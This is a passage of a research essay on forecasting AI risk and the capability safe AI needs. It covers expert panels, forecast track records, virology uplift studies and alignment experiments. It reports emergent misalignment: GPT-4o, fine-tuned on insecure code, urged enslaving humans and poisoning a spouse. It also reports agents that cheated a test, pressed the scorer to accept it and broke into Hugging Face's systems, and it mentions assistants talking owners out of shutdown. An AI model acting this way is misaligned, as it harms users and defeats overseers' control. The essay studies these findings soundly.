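The panellists were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human expert studies with models, two on cyber risk and one on sea level rise, and the models agreed with the humans on most quantities. They differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on quantities with no natural upper limit. Questions about how much capability a safe AI needs are more like these forecasts and quantities than like benchmark scores.

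*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports how 241 language models answered ESPAI's general extinction question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Kauk averaged five runs for each model, which removes some variation, but the differences between runs suggest that single answers would still have had a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

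It would be a mistake to treat this as 241 opinions. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of AI researchers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk himself doubts that the answers are independent judgements. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n respondents have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of this many independent respondents:

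Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 241 models provide about as much information as two independent ones. Correlated errors also weaken human panels. If the errors of the 125 experts on misaligned goals had a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because they had read the same books, the panel would provide about as much information as nine independent experts.

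More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. This rise may reflect greater capability, or just differences in the text the models were trained on or in their later training. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, so there is little sign that the models reached their estimates by reasoning.

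Language models may be more useful for finding faults in a question. In one of the repeated studies, Lorenz and Fritz noticed a persistent gap between the models' estimates and the human ones. They read the models' written reasons and found that the question hadn't made clear what respondents should assume. They reworded it and soon had consistent estimates, whereas a human panel would have had to meet again.

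### A questionnaire about value understanding

No panel has yet estimated how risk changes with an AI's understanding of human values. The following questionnaire shows how one could, and all its numbers are invented.

The experts imagine an AI assistant that handles a small bakery's buying, contracts and payments for a year. It is as able as a competent office manager in everything except value understanding. The owner reads a weekly summary and can stop the assistant at any time. The assistant can't change its own permissions. "Serious harm" means that someone dies or goes to hospital, or the bakery loses more than $100,000, because of something the assistant did that the owner hadn't asked for.

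The four levels describe what the assistant can predict when someone tests it. They leave open whether it acts on what it knows.

| Level | What the assistant can do when someone shows it a list of possible savings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pick out the ones the owner has explicitly forbidden |
| 2 | Also pick out the ones almost any owner would forbid, such as cancelling the fire insurance |
| 3 | Also pick out the ones that this owner or the customs of the trade rule out, such as dropping a supplier who helped the bakery through a bad year, and say when it is unsure |
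| 4 | Also predict what the owner would decide after long reflection, and which arguments would change her mind |

For each level, the experts consider 10,000 such assistants, each in a different bakery, and estimate how many will cause serious harm during the year. They give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence, as in IDEA. They estimate a count because the choice between percentages and odds can affect estimates of small risks. The table shows five experts' best guesses from the second round, after a discussion. Its last two columns apply a limit of 60 serious harms per 10,000 assistants.

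| Expert | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Acceptable levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 3 and 4 | Floor at 3 |
| B | 150 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 2, 3 and 4 | Floor at 2 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 2 and 3 | Floor at 2, ceiling at 3 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 100 | 200 | 1 | Ceiling at 1 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | All | Neither |
| Mean | 112 | 62 | 46 | 71 | 3 | Floor and ceiling both at 3 |
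| Median | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 2, 3 and 4 | Floor at 2 |

A and B think most harm comes from misunderstanding, so their risk estimates fall as capability rises and can only set a minimum capability. D thinks insight into people mainly helps a badly motivated assistant hide what it is doing, so D's estimates rise with capability and can only set a maximum. C agrees with A and B up to level 3 but worries that an assistant at level 4 could talk the owner out of stopping it. E thinks the risk depends on what the assistant cares about, regardless of how much it understands.

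Which levels are acceptable depends as much on the accepted risk as on the shape of the curve. By the mean estimates, every level is acceptable at a limit of 120, so there is no floor or ceiling. A limit of 80 gives a floor at level 2 and no ceiling. At 60, only level 3 is acceptable, and at 40, no level is. An owner who accepts no more than 40 would have to improve the safeguards or do without the assistant, because changing its value understanding in either direction would not lower the risk enough.

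The choice between mean and median also changes the result. With a limit of 60, the mean rules out level 4 because of D's estimate of 200, but the median allows it. Cooke's method could give a third answer. Suppose B, C and D earned weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on the test questions, and the other experts earned zero. The weighted means for levels 1 to 4 are then 93, 57, 56 and 115, so only levels 2 and 3 are acceptable. This example uses only best guesses, whereas in practice Cooke's method combines the experts' whole ranges. The organisers should choose their rule before they see any answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they like.

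The ranges matter as much as the best guesses. If C's adjusted range for level 4 runs from 13 to 360, C thinks a ceiling is likely but accepts that there may not be one. A report that gave only "ceiling at 3" would leave out that uncertainty.

It would also help if panelists estimated harms from misunderstanding and harms from misdirected competence separately. At level 4, A's estimate of 5 might consist of 2 from misunderstanding and 3 from misdirected competence, and D's estimate of 200 might consist of 3 and 197. They would then nearly agree about harms from misunderstanding, and the panel could focus on why D expects so many more from misdirected competence.

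Holding every other ability fixed isolates the effect of value understanding, but a model that improves only in that way may never exist, because models that get better at understanding people usually get better at other things too. SaferAI instead tells its experts to work out what else a model could do if it solved a given task. A second version of the questionnaire could do the same. C and D would then probably give higher estimates for levels 3 and 4, because the assistant would also be better at getting round its safeguards. A regulator deciding about a real product would need this second version, but the first would still be needed to find out whether understanding itself makes AI safer.

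The organisers should first try the questions out on a few people who think aloud as they answer. AI Impacts does this for ESPAI, asking test respondents to explain how they interpret each question and reach an answer. In the 272-expert study, a trial with six experts showed that the original threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, $10 billion, was too low because some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year. The study's organisers raised it to $100 billion, but this left no category for a loss of $50 billion.

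Three misreadings of the bakery questionnaire seem most likely. One test respondent might let the assistant's other abilities rise, reasoning that at level 4 it would be clever enough to disable the owner's stop button. Another might treat understanding as alignment, assuming that an assistant that can tell what the owner would forbid won't do it. A third might count a bakery that loses money because the owner gave a foolish order. Each would give a reasonable-looking number, so only hearing their reasoning would show that they had answered a different question.

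SaferAI's test with falsified estimates would be worth repeating here. The organisers could draft estimates with reasons, swap the figures for two of the levels, rewrite the reasons to match, and see whether each expert objects. A cybersecurity expert noticed this kind of falsification in SaferAI's test. If alignment experts didn't, a regulator could learn very little from their ranges about where the floor or the ceiling is.

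## How earlier forecasts of AI capability turned out

Nobody can yet check a panel's estimate of the floor or the ceiling against events. But such an estimate depends partly on what AI will be able to do and when. Experts have made many forecasts about that, and some of them can now be checked.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has collected many of these forecasts. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and climate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers to 38 of the 172 questions with what happened. FRI also runs the LEAP panel and has surveyed specialists about biological risk. Epoch AI scored the answers of the 421 people who took AI Digest's survey about 2025. Most respondents with experience working in AI had five years or less,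 and three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes.

The forecasts below are medians, except in the 2022 rows, which give the probability that each group assigned to what later happened.

| Made | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI's eventual scores on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Specialists 21.4%, 25%, 43.5%; superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% | Happened |
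| June–October 2022 | Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Specialists 8.6%; superforecasters 2.3% | Happened |
| Around the start of 2025 | Best score by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | AI Digest respondents 88% | 80.9% |
| Around the start of 2025 | The same for Cybench (cybersecurity) | AI Digest respondents 62% | 82% |
| Around the start of 2025 | The same for OSWorld (using a computer) | AI Digest respondents 60% | 72.6% |
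| Around the start of 2025 | The same for FrontierMath (very hard maths) | AI Digest respondents 40% | 40.7% |
| By early 2025 | When AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory test | Most experts and generalist forecasters: after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| August 2025 or later | Share of novices who finish three laboratory tasks with AI help | Specialists and superforecasters 27% | 5.2% |
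| November–December 2025 | Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | LEAP experts 14% | At least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | Longest 80% task horizon by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5; public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

### Maths problems, programming and task horizons

In 2022, neither specialists nor superforecasters thought it likely that language models would improve as much as they did on MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Across these tests and the Olympiad, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

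If the four results were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 by the specialists' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', which would favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But all four results depended on a general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each result alone favours the specialists by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

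Across all 38 questions, including those on subjects other than AI, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that superforecasters earned their title mainly in geopolitical tournaments. The habit of expecting little change probably helped them in those tournaments but made their AI forecasts worse.

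LEAP's experts made a similar mistake with LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert expected.

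The percentages make that miss look more precise than it is. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one when FRI asked the question, the forecast for 2026 amounts to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right by luck about one time in twenty. A lucky high score is also more likely over several sets of problems, because a lower score on a later set doesn't cancel it. The experts were very likely too cautious, but it is uncertain by how much. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so not all forecasters were cautious.

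METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "task horizon", which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Length is the time a human expert would need, though the model itself may finish much sooner. For example, a model with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert three hours.

When LEAP asked experts about METR's time horizon measure on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase expected over eight months. The forecast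 could still turn out close, but only if the record hardly rises again before the question resolves at the end of 2026.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which it was as likely as not to do so. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Many experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered each question without comparing it with the other.

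LEAP's long-range forecasts for FrontierMath don't resolve until 2030, but the public's forecast already looks low. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the public's forecast implies a rise of only about nine percentage points in five years.

### A danger threshold in virology

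A score on maths problems has little direct bearing on whether an AI is safe. FRI's study of biological risk is much more relevant to safety, because the forecasters themselves linked a particular capability to danger.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had gained various abilities. The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test.

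That test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, which 57 virologists helped write, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

Most of FRI's participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If a government had adopted this level as a capability ceiling and relied on the experts' forecasts, it would have planned its safeguards for the 2030s while companies were selling models above the ceiling.

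The timing forecast was badly wrong, but the experts may also have been wrong about what passing the test would mean. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

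| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About four people succeeded in the group with AI help and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But it does count against the forecasts, because if novices with AI help had a 16% chance of success, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes less than one time in 200.

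Experts therefore expected AI to pass the written test much later than it did, and to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Different people made the two forecasts, but the errors were in opposite directions, so no simple correction, such as assuming that everything will happen sooner, would have fixed both. Forecasts of how well AI understands values could go wrong in the same two ways. An AI might match human experts on a written test of moral judgement years before anyone expects it to, and its score might predict its behaviour at work less well than expected.

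The risk estimates are also hard to reconcile. In FRI's first study, the median expert estimated that the annual risk of an outbreak would be 1.5% once AI matched the best team of virologists. By the time FRI surveyed the forecasters for Active Site's trial, o3 had matched that team. Yet their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate without any new AI capability. Their question was also broader, because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, they lowered their estimate to 0.2%.

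The second group had a different makeup and may not have known about o3's result. It may also have assumed better safeguards, which the first group thought could greatly reduce the risk. The first group's median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders. Even so, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that experts who call a level of capability dangerous will still think so after AI reaches it.

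### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts about AI have been accurate or too high. AI Digest's respondents were close on FrontierMath and expected more progress than occurred on SWE-bench Verified. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion when they had expected $16 billion.

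An overestimate can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI found it puzzling that scores on SWE-bench Verified had stopped near 80%, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly would score about 84%. The respondents who forecast 88% may have judged the models well but overestimated how reliable the benchmark was.

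Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So the low forecasts for AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

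Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who registers, has a longer record on AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 of its AI questions, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023, and cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions. The 2021 analysis, which predates ChatGPT, found weak and inconclusive signs that the site's forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was.

Metaculus also publishes a running forecast of when "weakly general AI" will arrive, which stood at August 2028 in late July 2026. A move to a later date means the forecasters think their earlier one was too soon, which counts against the idea that everyone always underestimates AI. But a revision replaces one opinion with another, and nobody can score either until the event happens or the date passes.

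ESPAI's milestones are also difficult to score because no official body decides when AI has reached them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers in the 2016 round expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. AI arguably managed the essays by 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, about three years earlier than forecast. The translation forecast looks roughly right for everyday texts, but that depends on which people and texts one compares. The truck forecast hasn't come due. An error of three years is small beside the 17-year gap between the HLMI forecasts from ESPAI's two question formats in 2023, so these few milestones can't show whether AI researchers are good at forecasting.

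### Which group was more accurate

No group has done best on everything. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

The specialists' forecasts of AI's test scores were less wrong than the superforecasters', but in Active Site's trial the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. There were only 17 virologists, so part of their error could be due to chance in who took part. People who have worked in laboratories for decades may also find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails. An alignment researcher could have similar difficulty judging how an ordinary bakery owner would supervise an AI.

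Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between groups did. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no evidence that it beat simply extending the trend. The median's advantage over individuals is a reason to prefer it to a single famous expert's forecast, at least for questions of this kind. But a median can't correct an error that most of the panel shares, and most of the panel did share one on the mathematics and virology tests.

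### Short-term accuracy and views of risk

FRI checked whether the people in the tournament who forecast AI progress best also agreed about its dangers, which would have been a reason to give their view of the dangers extra weight. It found no such pattern, as the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

Other results are consistent with this. AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The most accurate fifth of the people who forecast the results of Active Site's trial put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small given how widely individual answers varied.

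A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill and views of risk are unrelated, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. Measurement error of this kind shrinks a correlation:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounts for a tenth of the variation and its true correlation with views of risk is 0.4, the observed correlation would be only 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. The standard error with 169 people is about 0.08, so FRI could easily have missed the connection. In addition, many of the questions were about climate or nuclear weapons, which a person may forecast well without any insight into AI.

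More questions would reduce the role of luck, but they wouldn't help determine whose view of AI risk is right if people with opposite views expect the same near-term events. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's participants agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If two people both expect a model to pass a test by 2027 and it does, the result is no evidence of which of them is right about extinction.

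FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. FRI asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. Scoring forecasts of these events would be more informative than scoring more forecasts of test results.

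### What carries over to required capability

Before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that existential risk is a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Judgments about the capability that safe AI needs have both problems. A forecast about a test score resolves within a few years, and anyone can look up the answer, but nobody will ever announce how well an AI had to understand people to be safe.

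Suppose one researcher thinks an assistant must agree with sensible adults in 99% of difficult cases before it is safe, and another thinks 90% is enough. A company sells a model that agrees in 95% of cases, and five years pass without a disaster. The researcher who chose 90% will feel vindicated, but the other can reply that safeguards or luck prevented a disaster. If there is a disaster, the researcher who chose 90% can say that the assistant understood its owner but didn't care. Neither outcome would settle their disagreement unless they had said beforehand which harms would count, under which safeguards, and how investigators would tell misunderstanding from bad motives.

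Even a carefully defined forecasting question can exclude an event that seems to settle it, and this can happen with a term like "release", which is much easier to define than "safe" or "understands human values". In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, days after the survey closed, the American government ordered that foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models be suspended. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

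Estimates of a floor or a ceiling are also conditional, since they are about how dangerous AI would be if it had a certain capability. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These are two points on a curve of risk against capability, which ESPAI doesn't supply. But at most one of the two scenarios will occur, so nobody will be able to score both estimates.

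Someone who says that a capability ceiling needn't concern anyone before 2035 is claiming both that AI below the ceiling is safe and that AI won't reach it for years. The record of earlier forecasts helps assess only the second claim. Capable forecasters have been wrong by five years or more about particular tests, mostly by expecting results too late. A regulator can allow for such errors by measuring new models often and having safeguards ready well before the median forecast of when they will be needed.

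## What alignment experiments and AI systems in use have shown

A regulator who frequently tests new models will learn what they can do, but not necessarily how they will behave. Researchers can study some of this behavior within weeks by training a model in a particular way and seeing what it does. People who understand these systems well enough to say how capable a safe AI must be should be able to predict many of the results.

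### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues published a result they had found by accident. They gave GPT-4o, the model then used in most versions of ChatGPT, extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes. It said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested poisoning him. Such answers made up 20% of its responses to a selected set of questions and 5.9% to a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave them. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

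The researchers also tried several variations, which Truthful AI's founder covers in a talk, Evans (2025), *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on insecure code had almost none when the users in the examples asked for it and gave a reason. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have picked up on what it means to slip flawed code to someone who trusts you.

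Before publishing, the group showed researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. In an announcement quoted by thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans wrote that the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Asking people to predict a result beforehand matters because they tend to find it less surprising once they know it. After publication, some people online said they had expected the result. One of them had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted it.

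This survey is good evidence that the field didn't expect emergent misalignment, but weaker evidence that its foresight is poor in general. Respondents rated their surprise and gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and Evans's announcement doesn't include the number of respondents. Researchers are also more likely to run such a survey after a strange result, and surprising results get more publicity, so the field could predict most experiments correctly and still appear to have poor foresight.

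Some people did better at predicting later results. One early explanation was that the fine-tuning had reversed the prohibitions OpenAI taught GPT-4o after pretraining. If so, the effect shouldn't appear in a "base" model, which has had only pretraining. thezvi doubted the explanation, and got an estimate from the AI model Claude 3.7 that there was an 85% chance the effect would appear in base models. By April, Evans's group had found it there, and it was stronger than in finished models tested the same way. Janus, a commentator who hadn't yet read the paper, expected the effect to be stronger in more capable models, and it was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. These are only a few predictions from one blog post, but they suggest that people are much better at predicting what will follow from a surprising result than at predicting the result itself.

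### Measuring the model instead of asking people

Some researchers now think emergent misalignment needn't have been a surprise. A language model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, and prompts that it treats as similar get similar lists. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original models, before any harmful training, to average these numbers over the harmful training examples and measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average. The closer a prompt was to the average, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance and how bad the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closer of any two prompts always got the worse answer.

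Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer of each network, so their figure is probably stronger than it would be for a single new prompt. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal numbers before the narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

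Once somebody has thought to look for the damage, both methods help predict where it will appear. They may not carry over easily from one case to another. When Li and colleagues reformatted the training examples without changing their content, the effect shrank by about half on average. An adjustment derived from one misaligned model made a second one worse, although an adjustment derived from the second model itself helped.

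Findings also differ on how suddenly the misalignment sets in. Evans's group saw it increase gradually during training. The 2025 review *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that three of six studies found an abrupt change. If the change is abrupt, developers who check a model at intervals could have little warning.

### Guessing which experiment will work

Emergent misalignment is a single case. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on 45 pairs of research ideas about language models. The experts read descriptions of both ideas in each pair and said which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five researchers judged each topic. Most had published on their topic.

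The experts' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts could have some skill, but not a lot, at least on pairs this difficult and with about nine minutes for each judgement.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the answers, and those five people scored 60%. That score isn't evidence of skill, because if five people toss coins for nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier papers scored 64.4%, getting seven more pairs right than the experts' majority vote. On a much larger test that no humans took, it scored 77%, while ordinary models did no better than chance.

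*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers did poorly at predicting the main results of six AI safety experiments, as did ten leading AI models. For each experiment, three or four researchers made predictions, including the one running it.

AI models do better on routine engineering. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 288 proposed changes would affect scores on machine-learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. When scores changed a lot, all five models predicted smaller changes than occurred. This underestimation, as Bansal and colleagues call it, isn't necessarily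 a mistake, because a forecaster who can account for only half of the variation should make predictions that are closer to the average than the results are. But such forecasters are least likely to predict the largest effects, which matter most for safety.

Another approach is to simulate how people will use a model and count what goes wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test in which researchers registered forecasts of GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour before its release. Those forecasts didn't clearly support either of the study's two hypotheses. The researchers then revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and the revised forecasts strongly supported one hypothesis. That support became marginal when the researchers corrected their data, which they did after seeing the outcomes.

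Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The agents' best method for fixing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. This counts against relying on human intuition about how to fix a model, but it doesn't show that the agents could predict which methods would work, since their best method was picked after testing.

These studies give little reason to think alignment researchers can work out by judgement alone how capable a safe AI must be. Most of the experiments tested much simpler questions, and the researchers could look up the answers afterwards.

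### Knowing better and behaving worse

Experiments can also show whether an AI that understands people's values better behaves more safely. By some measures, language models understand those values well. In a 2025 comparison, Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly higher than that of the professional ethicist who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times*. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, and someone who writes a good advice column isn't necessarily a good judge of what a particular person would object to. Still, GPT-4o's advice could easily have come from someone with ordinary moral understanding.

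It is also the model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned. A few thousand examples of insecure code are unlikely to have erased what it knew about right and wrong, and its new answers suggest that it still had that knowledge. A model that goes from writing insecure code to praising Nazis must have grouped the two together as bad. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the models had linked the code with other harmful things in their training data. The magazine concludes that AI seems to separate good from bad but doesn't seem to prefer either.

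The fine-tuned model's answers about itself reflected some of this. When the researchers asked for ratings out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. Those answers prompted them to investigate. Researchers at OpenAI later found that more fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment. So a small amount of training can change a model's behavior in either direction, probably without much change in what it understands.

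Greater capability made this problem worse. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed some, GPT-4o more, and GPT-4.1 more again. thezvi points out that a model has to recognise a security flaw to learn anything about malice from it. He expects the effect to peak, because even more capable models may work out that the training was only about code. If he is right, the trend in today's models could mislead anyone trying to set a capability limit for later ones.

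Understanding also helped in one of Evans's variations, in which a model learned to write insecure code for users who had a legitimate reason to want it, such as a classroom exercise. That model stayed well behaved. A model that couldn't tell a classroom exercise from sabotage would presumably have reacted to both in the same way.

Experts drew opposite lessons from the result. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, called it evidence of a huge unsolved problem, because so little training had undone the model's alignment. Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about how capable AI can safely become, thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if secure code and kindness are linked inside a model, developers may be able to make AI much more capable before it turns on people. He added that it was "not like anybody including me had a solid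 scale" for how far they could go.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Betley and colleagues had to train their model on bad examples, but in 2026 some of the most capable AI systems went beyond what they were allowed to do even though no one had meant to teach them to.

In July, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. They found a way to cheat on the test, spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and broke into Hugging Face's systems along the way. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) also published a short summary under the same title.

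One agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, according to a comment on the LessWrong post about the investigation. At least one agent therefore understood the activity well enough to object. The others may not have understood what was happening, which would be a failure of value understanding, or they may have understood and continued anyway, which would be a failure of alignment. A single refusal isn't enough evidence to tell which was more common.

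The incident surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators and one of the safety experts McLean interviewed. She calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She has thought for years about how AI might escape control, so her surprise suggests that people can know the arguments without being able to predict when or how such behaviour will appear.

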